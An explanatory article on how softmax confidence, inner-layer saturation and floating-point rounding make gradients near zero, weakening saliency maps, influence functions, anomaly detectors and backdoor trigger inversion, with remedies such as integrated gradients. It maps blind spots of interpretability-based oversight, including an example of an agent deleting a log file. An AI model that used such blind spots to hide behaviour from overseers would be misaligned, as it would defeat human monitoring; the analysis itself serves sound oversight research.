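# Why gradient-based oversight tools can go quiet on confident models

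## What gradient-based tools measure and why confidence can shrink it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, people have to inspect it after training to find out why it gave a certain output or whether it hides a behaviour they would object to. Many of their tools use gradients. A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes by a tiny amount. For example, it can measure how much the score for "dog" changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

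Gradients are popular because backpropagation, the procedure that computes them during training, gives the sensitivity of one output to every pixel, internal value and weight in a single backward pass. Changing each of these one at a time and rerunning the network would take millions of runs.

A gradient describes the network at only one point. If the function is flat around that point, the gradient is close to zero, and a tool that relies on it will rate whatever it is inspecting as unimportant. Confidence is one of several reasons a network flattens out. When a model gives its answer a probability near one, the arithmetic of its output layer forces certain gradients towards zero, however much the answer matters.

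### Scores, probabilities and the loss

Take a network that sorts images into classes, or a language model that picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its vocabulary. For every option i the network computes a raw score z_i, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the list of logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

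The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The margin, m, is the chosen answer's logit minus its rival's. With only two options, the probability of the chosen answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Below, "confidence" means the probability p that the model assigns to its chosen answer, whether or not that answer is right.

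Training also needs a loss, a number to minimize. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the target, the option the model is being trained to pick. The loss is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p falls to zero. In *Ghosts of Softmax*, Sao (2026) writes it in terms of logits, as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, minus the target's logit.

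### Why the gradient shrinks with confidence

That form makes the gradient easy to find. For any option y,

log p_y = z_y − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Now nudge a single logit z_i. The first term responds only if i is y, and then at a rate of exactly 1. The second term changes at the rate exp(z_i) divided by the whole sum, which is just p_i. So the slope of log p_y is 1 − p_y along its own logit and −p_i along each rival's. Put together:

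gradient of log p_y = e_y − p

Here p is the list of probabilities and e_y is the "one-hot" target, a list with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the log-probability with its signs reversed. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the gradient of the first option's log-probability is (0.10, −0.07, −0.03).

If p is the probability of y, then by Pythagoras the squared length of this vector is (1 − p)² plus the squares of the rivals' probabilities. Because those probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1 − p, their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The length is therefore at most √2 × (1 − p). Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Shared Prefixes Hide*, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, each derive this ceiling, along with a floor slightly above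 1 − p, which the gradient reaches when the rivals share the leftover probability evenly. In the three-option example, the length is 0.126 and the ceiling is 0.141. The two bounds are close together and both shrink as p rises, so a confident prediction necessarily has a short gradient at the logits.

Most tools go past the logits and compute the gradient with respect to a pixel, an activation or a weight. By the chain rule, this gradient is e_y − p multiplied by the Jacobian, the table of slopes that records how each logit responds to each of those quantities. Its size is therefore at most √2 × (1 − p) times the Jacobian's largest stretch. A Jacobian that grew fast enough could cancel the shrinkage from 1 − p, but it would have to grow very fast. Suppose someone multiplies the weights of the final layer by c. The logits become c times as sensitive to the layers below, but the margin also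 grows c-fold, so 1 − p falls roughly like exp(−cm), which more than offsets the added sensitivity when c is large.

Curvature at the logits shrinks along with slope as a model becomes confident, so a tool that measures both can still return a weak signal. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. For cross-entropy at the logits, its entries are p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, or diag(p) − pp^T in matrix notation. These are the rates at which the probabilities respond to the logits. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the Hessian's largest curvature by the sum of its diagonal, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That bound goes to zero as the probabilities approach a one-hot list. It is also never more than 2 × (1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class, so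 curvature shrinks at least as fast as slope, up to a constant.

### Margins of 2, 5 and 10

A case with two options shows how fast this happens. The table lists the sizes of the slopes and the curvature with respect to the margin.

| Margin | Probability p | Cross-entropy gradient | Cross-entropy curvature | Negative log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 1 |
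| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |

The margin grows fivefold from the first row to the last. The cross-entropy gradient falls by a factor of about 2,600.

The last column belongs to a different loss, the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). With two options it is exactly minus the margin, so its slope has size 1 at any level of confidence. With more options it equals minus the target's logit plus the logarithm of the rivals' exponentials alone. Differentiate that and the slope is −1 along the target's logit and p_i / (1 − p) along each rival's. Compare this with cross-entropy, whose slopes are −(1 − p) and p_i, and an identity drops out:

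cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

Yu and colleagues prove this for each coordinate, then use the Jacobian to extend the result to the weights. They also show that the gradient of the negative log-odds at the logits always has a length between 1 and √2, so confidence cannot shrink it to zero there.

The identity implies that the two gradients point in the same direction for any single prediction. The factor 1 − p scales every pixel's gradient equally, so it doesn't change how a tool ranks the pixels of one image against each other. The factor causes problems when a tool compares gradients across predictions or adds them up. For example, a document's gradient sums the contributions of many tokens, and under cross-entropy the tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute almost nothing, whatever their content.

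Rescaling the gradient afterwards also has a limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the top logit's margin over every rival passes about 16, the standard computation rounds the gradient at the top logit to exactly zero, while the rivals' tiny gradients stay nonzero. Liu and colleagues show that the entries, which should sum to zero, then no longer do. This makes the gradient's direction wrong as well as its size, and rescaling can't correct the direction.

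Local information can badly underestimate a large change in the loss. Suppose the margin is 10 and someone removes the evidence the model relied on, which moves the margin to −10 and flips the answer. The loss rises from almost nothing to 10, but a forecast from the slope and curvature at the starting point puts it at about 0.01, a thousand times too low. Adding higher derivatives would not fix the forecast. Sao, who studies the safe size of training steps, shows that the full series of derivatives for the two-option loss is reliable only within a distance √(m² + π²) of the starting margin m. At a margin of 10 that distance is about 10.5, and the margin moves by 20. Curvature is a poor way to estimate this limit, because it falls exponentially as the margin grows, while the reliable distance grows only in proportion.

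### Two things a reader may want from a gradient

A gradient of 0.000045 is still the correct slope. Whether it misleads depends on whether the reader wants to know what a small change would do now or what the output depended on.

The simplest illustration comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It uses a network with one input and one ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

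f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, correctly reflecting that a small change, such as moving x to 1.9 or 2.1, doesn't affect the output. But the output would be 0 if x were 0, so the gradient gives x no credit for an output that is entirely due to it.

The same paper turns this into a requirement for attribution methods, called sensitivity, which plain gradients don't meet. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

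Explaining what an output depended on requires a baseline, an alternative to compare the input against. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the baseline among the choices that define a method. They note that most of these methods are designed to divide the difference between the prediction at the input and the prediction at the baseline. A plain gradient compares the input only with its immediate neighbours, which all give nearly the same prediction on a plateau.

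A small gradient can be informative when the question is about small changes, such as whether slight camera noise could change a classification or how far the next small training step will move a prediction. Overseers more often need to know which feature drove a decision, which training example taught a behaviour, or which input pattern would trigger a hidden behaviour. For those questions, a tiny gradient is weak evidence that no such feature, example or pattern exists.

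### Confidence is not correctness

Gradients can shrink even when the model is wrong. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. An image classifier gave its top answer a probability of 1.0 on the first image and 0.998 on the second. The first answer was right, but the second was wrong, and the model ranked the true label only 27th.

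By the bound above, the gradient of the log-probability of that wrong answer has a length of at most 0.003 at the logits. For the true label, the length is about 1.41, some 500 times as large, because the model gives that label almost no probability. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore large on confident mistakes, but computing it requires the right label. A person inspecting a model in use often doesn't have that label and differentiates the log-probability of the model's own answer instead. That gradient is small whenever the model is confident, whether the answer is right or wrong.

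In this example, the logits contain information that the probabilities have lost, because softmax keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level. Akhavan Attar and colleagues summarise that level as the negative free energy (the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials), which is 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one.

Lin and colleagues encounter the same problem in training. A smaller language model, the student, writes text, and a stronger one, the teacher, scores each token. If the student gives its token probability q and the teacher gives it a lower probability t, the downward correction at that token's logit has size (1 − q) × log(q / t). When the teacher's probability is 0.1, a student at 0.95 receives a correction of about 0.11, while a student at 0.999, which disagrees with the teacher slightly more, receives about 0.002. The smaller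 value correctly predicts that the next update will hardly change the student, but the token still needs correction.

### Three places where a network can be flat

The flatness discussed so far comes mostly from the final softmax. Confidence produces this kind directly, and it affects any tool that differentiates a probability, a log-probability or the cross-entropy of the model's own answer. It is also the easiest kind to avoid, by differentiating the logit, the margin or the negative log-odds instead, since those gradients don't contain the factor 1 − p.

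Flatness can also arise in the layers inside the network, where changing the loss does not help. The ReLU example contains no softmax and no probabilities, so confidence has nothing to do with its zero gradient. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as the flattening of a model's output around the input, and treats it as a problem even though the output it uses is a logit. In language models, inner flatness can also come from the attention layers, which use a softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token receives. The slopes of those weights follow the same formula, diag(a) − aa^T, where a is the list of attention weights. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token is therefore insensitive to small changes in its attention scores, even if the model is highly uncertain about its final answer. To get past this kind of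 flatness, a method has to examine the model at points other than the input. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output was still changing.

The remaining place is the loss as a function of the weights, where the Hessian splits into two parts. The first is the curvature at the logits, diag(p) − pp^T, carried back to the weights through the Jacobian. The second is the network's own curvature multiplied by the prediction errors, which are the gaps between the probabilities and the one-hot target. Liu and colleagues prove that both parts vanish as the predictions converge to the correct labels, if the network's first and second derivatives stay bounded. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reaches the same limit for smooth networks through an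 upper bound on the largest curvature that goes to zero with the errors. Correctness matters here, because on a confident mistake the first part is still small but the errors are large, so the second part need not vanish.

Liu and colleagues show the role of confidence by contrast with label smoothing, which trains the model toward a probability slightly below one, say 0.9, for the correct class and spreads the rest over the other classes. With ten classes and that target, the sum of the curvatures at the logits settles near 0.19 instead of falling to zero, and the weight curvature also stays positive as long as the Jacobian does not vanish. Limiting confidence therefore preserves curvature. But confidence is not the only cause of flat directions, the directions in weight space along which the loss barely curves. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit, including its bias,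 and halving those coming out leaves every output unchanged, so the loss is exactly flat along that path at any level of confidence.

How often trained models actually reach the flat region is a separate, empirical matter. The algebra fixes only what follows if they do, and what follows differs from tool to tool, because the tools take different derivatives:

- A saliency map takes the derivative of a class score with respect to every input feature, at the input itself.
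- Attribution patching takes the derivative of an output measure, such as the gap between two logits, with respect to an internal activation, and multiplies it by a proposed change in that activation to estimate the effect of making the change.
- An influence function takes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, once for a training example and once for a query, and combines them through the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how reweighting the example would change the prediction.
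- Fact tracing in language models applies such weight gradients to training documents, whose gradients are sums over tokens.
- Tools that look for flat directions take second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.
- Gradient-based anomaly detectors take the gradient of some loss on a new input, often with respect to the weights, and look for an unusual size or direction.
- Trigger inversion takes the derivative of a loss for a suspected target answer with respect to a candidate input pattern, and follows it downhill in search of a pattern that sets off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model.

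## How far training pushes models into the flat region

The softmax makes gradients small for confident predictions, but how small depends on how confident trained models become. At a probability p of 0.8, the factor 1 − p is 0.2, which is a minor problem at worst. At 0.9999999, the factor is 0.0000001, which removes almost all of the gradient. Image classifiers trained for a very long time often reach probabilities this high, as do language models scored on their own output, but language models predicting ordinary text mostly do not.

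### Why the margin keeps growing

With two options, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss is positive at every finite margin and keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never reaches a minimum. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights of its final layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example without changing any answers. At an initial margin of 2, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018.

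Plain gradient descent moves slowly in the flat region because the slope shrinks as the margin grows. In the simplest case, where a single weight equals the margin m, the margin grows at a rate of about exp(−m), so after training time t it is roughly log t. Reaching a margin of 10 then takes about 148 times as long as reaching 5. Soudry and colleagues published the classical analysis in 2018, which covers data that a linear rule can separate without error. Liu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that training without a penalty on large weights maximizes the margin, while the weights grow only logarithmically.

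Many networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which can push margins beyond the modest levels that logarithmic growth would produce in most models. These optimizers divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that once gradients change slowly, Adam's step is proportional to |g| / (|g| + ε), where g is the gradient and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. The step stays close to full size as long as |g| is much larger than ε. It starts to shrink only when |g| falls to about 10⁻⁸, at a margin near log(1/ε), or 18.4.

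Adam effectively cancels the factor 1 − p during training, but an inspection tool that reads the raw gradient doesn't correct for it. Training can therefore continue at nearly full speed through a region where the tool has almost no gradient to measure.

### The vanishing Hessian

Growing confidence also flattens the loss as a function of the weights. The theorem of Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier implies that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature along the most sharply curved direction, goes to zero as the predictions converge to the correct labels. The theorem assumes that the network's first and second derivatives stay bounded.

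Their proof also yields a rate. Let A bound the size of the Jacobian and B bound the second derivatives of each logit. For one training example with probability p on the correct class, the curvature is at most

2 × (1 − p) × (A² + B)

The Hessian of the whole training loss is an average over examples, so its size depends on the average of 1 − p. The theorem applies when the model fits all the examples. A model that fits 90% of them almost perfectly, but whose predictions on the rest remain uncertain, can still have plenty of curvature.

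The boundedness condition seems hard to satisfy, because margins usually grow with the weights, and larger weights tend to mean larger derivatives. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c^L and the Jacobian by c^(L−1). The bound A² therefore grows as a power of c, while 1 − p falls exponentially in c^L. Because 1 − p shrinks faster than A² grows, the conclusion still holds in this case even though the condition fails.

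The theorem also applies only to the end of training. Earlier, the largest eigenvalue often rises, a pattern called progressive sharpening, until it reaches a stability limit of about 2 divided by the learning rate. Liu and colleagues saw both phases in one narrow network. The loss oscillated early, while curvature was high, and spiked late in training. The late spikes disappeared when they switched to 64-bit arithmetic.

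### When the gradient rounds to exactly zero

Those late spikes come from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent values as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but it has only 24 significant binary digits, so 1 plus 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1.

To avoid overflow, standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit from all of them, which makes the top exponential exactly 1. It then adds the rivals' exponentials, which total exp(−m), where m is the top logit's margin over all rivals combined. When exp(−m) is too small to change the sum in floating-point arithmetic, the sum stays at 1 and the top probability is exactly 1. If the top class is the target, the gradient on its logit, p − 1, is then exactly zero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this failure softmax collapse.

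The computed gradient rounds to exactly zero at a margin of about log 2 times the number of significant bits. That margin is 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.996. Training code often computes the loss in 32 bits even when the rest of the model runs in bfloat16. An inspection script that computes the loss in bfloat16 would get a gradient of exactly zero for predictions that are confident but not extreme.

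Barron and colleagues fix the problem by rearranging the formula. The standard code computes the target's gradient as 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) − 1, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Their version computes −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)), which is algebraically the same but keeps the small number in the numerator, where rounding doesn't erase it. For logits of 9, −9 and −9 with the first as the target, the standard code returns zero and theirs returns about −3 × 10⁻⁸. The new formula stays accurate up to a margin m of about 88.

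They tested it on small arithmetic tasks. In one, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 31 with strong weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The results with Adam's default ε were:

| Precision of the loss | Rounding margin | Final margin, standard | Final margin, fixed | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 93.3% | 100% |
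| 32-bit | 16.6 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 94.3% | 100% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 100% | 100% |

The damage was worse without weight decay. On a task involving sums of squares, the standard loss hit the 32-bit limit around step 1,250, and test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%. With the fixed version, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

The fix helps an overseer less than these results suggest. It restores the gradient's correct direction, so a tool can safely rescale it. But the gradient is still tiny, at −3 × 10⁻⁸, so a tool that compares raw gradients across predictions will still rank this prediction at the bottom.

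### How many tokens go silent, and which ones

Barron and colleagues describe the extreme margins in their experiments as "uncommon in standard large-scale training". Measurements on language models partly bear this out.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 110 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At each step it processed about 131,000 tokens, of which roughly 4,000, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. Besides common words and punctuation, the tokens that collapsed most often included "example", "org" and "last", which come from boilerplate such as "example.org" and forms asking for a first and last name. A much larger share collapsed in VGG11, an image classifier, reaching about half the samples after a million steps without weight decay.

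The share of affected tokens is also much higher in reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own output and receives rewards for good results. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on tasks that require writing code to operate apps. They report that rounding made the gradients wrong for roughly 30 to 40% of tokens.

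No single cause stands out for the tenfold difference, because the two studies differ in model size, training method and text. One likely contributor is that Petrenko and colleagues measured tokens the model had produced itself, rather than web text written by people, and a model tends to produce tokens to which it assigns high probability.

Both figures count only gradients that round to zero or come out wrong, which in 32-bit arithmetic requires a probability of about 0.9999999. At a probability of 0.99, a token's gradient doesn't round to zero, but it has already lost about 99% of its size at the target logit. The share of tokens with very small gradients must therefore be larger than either figure.

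Many of these near-zero gradients are harmless. Petrenko and colleagues note that the affected tokens were often programming-language syntax or chat-template formatting, such as the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Few overseers need to know why a model produced such tokens. Correcting these gradients also made little difference to training, mostly because they were so small to begin with.

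A token can also be certain because the model made the decision earlier. Suppose an agent's written reasoning concludes that it should delete a particular log file. By the time the agent writes the command, the file's name may be almost certain. An overseer who wants to know what led to the command would naturally differentiate the probability of the file's name, but that gradient would be close to zero. The informative gradient, if there is one, is at an earlier token, where the model could still have chosen differently.

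Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that such tokens are common. In their student-and-teacher experiments, they looked at tokens where the two models nearly agreed and tokens to which the student gave a probability of at least 0.95 but the teacher gave a lower one. Together these made up 73 to 75% of the text but contributed less than 0.5% of the total training signal at the logits. When they hid parts of the student's earlier reasoning from it and measured the same tokens again, the tokens' share of the signal rose to 16 to 23%.

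So a good part of the quiet text depended on earlier reasoning and was not just formatting. But the 73 to 75% figure reflects both the student's confidence and its agreement with the teacher, which produces a weak signal whether or not the student is confident.

### What keeps models out of the flat region

Ordinary text limits how confident a model becomes. If a phrase continues in two ways equally often, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradients for the two continuations then cancel on average, but each has a length of 0.71 at the logits. More training doesn't shrink these gradients unless it repeats the same passages so often that the model memorizes which continuation comes where. This is the main reason to expect gradient tools to keep working on much of the text a language model processes.

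Label smoothing directly limits the margin. In the earlier example, with ten classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the margin over each other class is log 81, or about 4.4, and a larger margin raises it.

Weight decay is not a fully reliable safeguard. Liu and colleagues argue that it keeps margins below the rounding threshold in most practical training, and that the noise from training on small random batches delays collapse further. In the addition task above, however, weight decay stopped the margin from growing only at 17.9, which is past the 32-bit threshold and so too high to help an overseer. Petrenko and colleagues also used weight decay and still found their 30 to 40%. They applied it to small add-on matrices, where it pulls the model back towards its starting point rather than towards small margins.

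The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm can matter more. Petrenko and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. On the app tasks with the larger model, GRPO, a popular algorithm, had lowered entropy by 57% at its best checkpoint. DAPO, a variant that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, had roughly quadrupled it. Both started from the same model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more certain.

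### Whether input gradients become less useful

None of this shows that a tool fails as training goes on. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) tests this most directly. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks trained long after they fit their data seem to become robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. The attack they used, projected gradient descent, finds these changes by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If that gradient stops being informative, the attack fails and the network looks robust.

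Van den Beemt and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for a million steps with cross-entropy. Late in training, its apparent robustness to attack jumped. They then repeated the attack, but shrank the logits before computing the loss so that no two differed by more than 20. This attack succeeded on practically every image, which showed that the network had been vulnerable all along.

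Shrinking the logits changes the model's confidence but not its weights, internal features or ranking of the classes, so this experiment is the closest available to a test of confidence alone. It tests an extreme case, however, in which rounding stopped the attack. This version of the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small but accurate gradients would not have stopped it. Using 64-bit arithmetic removed the false robustness entirely in a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, but only postponed it in the ResNet, whose logits grew faster.

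The scope is narrower still, because the ResNet lacked batch normalization, a standard component that keeps internal values in a steady range. The earlier work had found no delayed robustness when batch normalization was present. False robustness also had causes other than confidence. The digit network showed the same false robustness when trained with squared error, a loss without softmax. In that case, Adam's steps had become too large and many units had stopped responding to any input. A variant of Adam that limits the step size prevented this.

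Other studies that follow gradients through training find no such decline, although they look at less extreme models. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 vision transformers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the data). Longer training gave sparser saliency maps, concentrated on fewer parts of the image, regardless of weight decay. Accuracy also rose, from about 67% to nearly 80% in one typical setting, so the longer-trained models had learned more too. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) follows a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes. Its saliency map was noise after one epoch and had a smooth, sensible structure by the fourth. That map used the gradient of a logit, which doesn't contain the factor 1 − p, and the plots were rescaled to show only shape.

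The size of a gradient can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, makes saliency maps easier to read while making the gradients smaller. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why both happen together in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the most they can shift a score is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Training against such attacks reduces that sum, and penalties on sums of absolute values tend to drive many entries to zero, leaving only a few pixels that matter. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks and confirm the pattern in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even weak adversarial training, which barely changed accuracy, made gradients markedly smaller and sparser,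 while weight decay did not increase sparsity.

Saliency maps that are easy to read can still be unreliable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also finds that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable when noise is added to the image, but it calls the resulting explanations sometimes brittle. Smoothing the network's internal features during training made the explanations more coherent.

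These comparisons change the features a network learns without holding its confidence fixed. A clean test would train otherwise identical networks to different levels of confidence, avoid rounding errors, and compare how well the same tool works on each. We know of no such study.

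## Saliency maps: the camera that the gradient missed

A saliency map brightens each pixel of an image in proportion to the size of its gradient. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that such a map can highlight the wrong part of the picture. They used GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. When they differentiated that probability with respect to the pixels, most bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it.

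To check whether the network really relied on those regions, Sundararajan and colleagues turned them black and ran the network again. The top label was still "reflex camera", and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the bright pixels in the altered image's saliency map still lay off the camera. Other images showed the same kind of failure.

Probabilities this close to one can hide real changes, which are easier to see in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Blanking the regions raised the log-odds from 5.07 to 5.67, so on balance those regions had favoured other labels. The map could not have shown this, because it used the absolute value of each gradient, which treats evidence for and against a label alike. That still doesn't explain why the camera itself was dim.

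The model's confidence also doesn't explain why the gradient missed the camera. The gradient of a probability equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds. That factor is only about 0.006 here, but it scales every pixel equally, so differentiating the log-odds would have given the same picture.

### Brightening an image from black

To see where the network's output flattened, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty randomly chosen ImageNet images and multiplied every pixel by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). They plotted the probability of the top label against α for each image. Every curve flattened as the image got brighter, and most had flattened by α = 0.2.

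A softmax can produce such a curve by itself because a probability cannot exceed one, but the curves also flattened for images whose final probability was well below one. The logits flattened too, as did the activations in intermediate layers, measured by their distance from their values on the full image. Using logits instead of probabilities therefore only partly solved the problem for GoogLeNet.

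At low brightness, the gradients were large and the saliency map's brightest pixels lay on the camera. As α rose, the gradients shrank almost to zero and the region above the camera gained importance. The map for the full-brightness photograph therefore reflected small, late changes to a score that had reached most of its final value while the image was still dark.

A small language model gave even clearer evidence that confidence was not responsible for the small gradients. In 20 passages, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) up from zero, and all but one of the curves were flat by the end. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model assigned "than" a probability of 0.53. The word "more" obviously matters here, yet its gradient was −0.0009, and no other word's gradient was larger than 0.0054. At that probability,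 p(1 − p) is almost at its maximum of 0.25, so the output softmax was hardly shrinking the gradients.

How much the output flattens varies by network. In one that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, the outputs for 25 active molecules flattened only over roughly the last tenth of the path.

These results were surprising because flat gradients make a network hard to train, which suggests that a well-trained network shouldn't have them. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesized that an important feature has a large gradient early in training, while the network is learning to use it, and that the gradient saturates only after the network has learned the feature well. By then the input is far from the decision boundary, where the label would change. If so, flatness is a by-product of successful learning and would tend to grow alongside confidence without being caused by it.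 The measurements fit the hypothesis, but they come from finished networks, so they cannot show when the gradients flattened.

### Adding up gradients along the path

If the informative gradients occur at low brightness, an obvious remedy is to collect them there. Integrated gradients does this by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x.

Suppose the image moves a small distance dα along the straight line between the two. Pixel i then changes by (x_i − x′_i) dα. The output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its change. Each term in that sum is one pixel's share of the change in output, and adding up a pixel's shares over the whole path gives its score:

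IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always sum to the total change in output, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. If g(α) is the output at point α, the sum of the scores over all pixels is the integral of g′(α) from 0 to 1, which equals g(1) − g(0), or F(x) − F(x′).

In the earlier ReLU example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the plain gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 instead uses the slope at every point on the path x = 2α, as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its integral over α is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives x a score of 1.

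On a real network the integral becomes a sum over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in output. This check catches numerical errors, but it can't confirm that the credit went to the right pixels, because every smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total.

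The researchers prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. But it can still give odd results. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the example of max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₁ gets all the credit, even though x₂ would keep the output at 2 if x₁ were 0.

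In the "than" example, integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, by far the largest of any word, and the scores summed to 0.532, compared with a probability of 0.531. Sundararajan and colleagues ran a removal test on 150 randomly chosen photographs. They ranked the pixels by each method and blackened the top 5,000, about a tenth of the image, 100 at a time. Blackening the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the network's score more than blackening those that the plain gradient ranked highest.

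In this test, a score can fall simply because scattered black pixels make the image unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The test also favors a method that uses black as its baseline. A second test avoided both problems by measuring how much of each map fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the object. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside the box for 82 of 100 images, though the average advantage was only 8.4 percentage points. This measure is also flawed, because a network may legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

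Integrated gradients has also exposed faults that an overseer would want to know about. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores showed that the model treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Noise from the flat stretch

Integrated gradients also adds in the gradients from the flat part of the path. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani and colleagues tested whether these gradients contribute little, using three classifiers and 2,500 ImageNet images. They split each path at the point where the logit of the labelled class had completed 90% of its total change, then computed separate scores for the early stretch and the flat stretch.

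| Network | Average split point (α) | Size of flat-stretch scores relative to early-stretch scores | Faithfulness, whole path | Faithfulness, early stretch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

By completeness, the scores from the flat stretch sum to only a tenth of the change in output. But the individual scores were large, and the positive and negative ones mostly cancelled. On Inception-v3, they dominated the final map. Its cosine similarity was 0.88 with the flat stretch's map and 0.63 with the early stretch's (1 means two maps are identical up to scale). The maps from the two stretches had a similarity of only 0.26 with each other.

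Gradients can be large where the output is flat along the path, because the path moves in only one direction while the gradient covers every direction. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) plotted the slope along the path and the size of the gradient for one image. From α = 0.3 onwards the slope was close to zero, but the gradient stayed large. Images right next to the path can score much higher or lower than those on it, and the gradient reflects these differences even though those images are not on the path. This noise doesn't average out, because the gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar.

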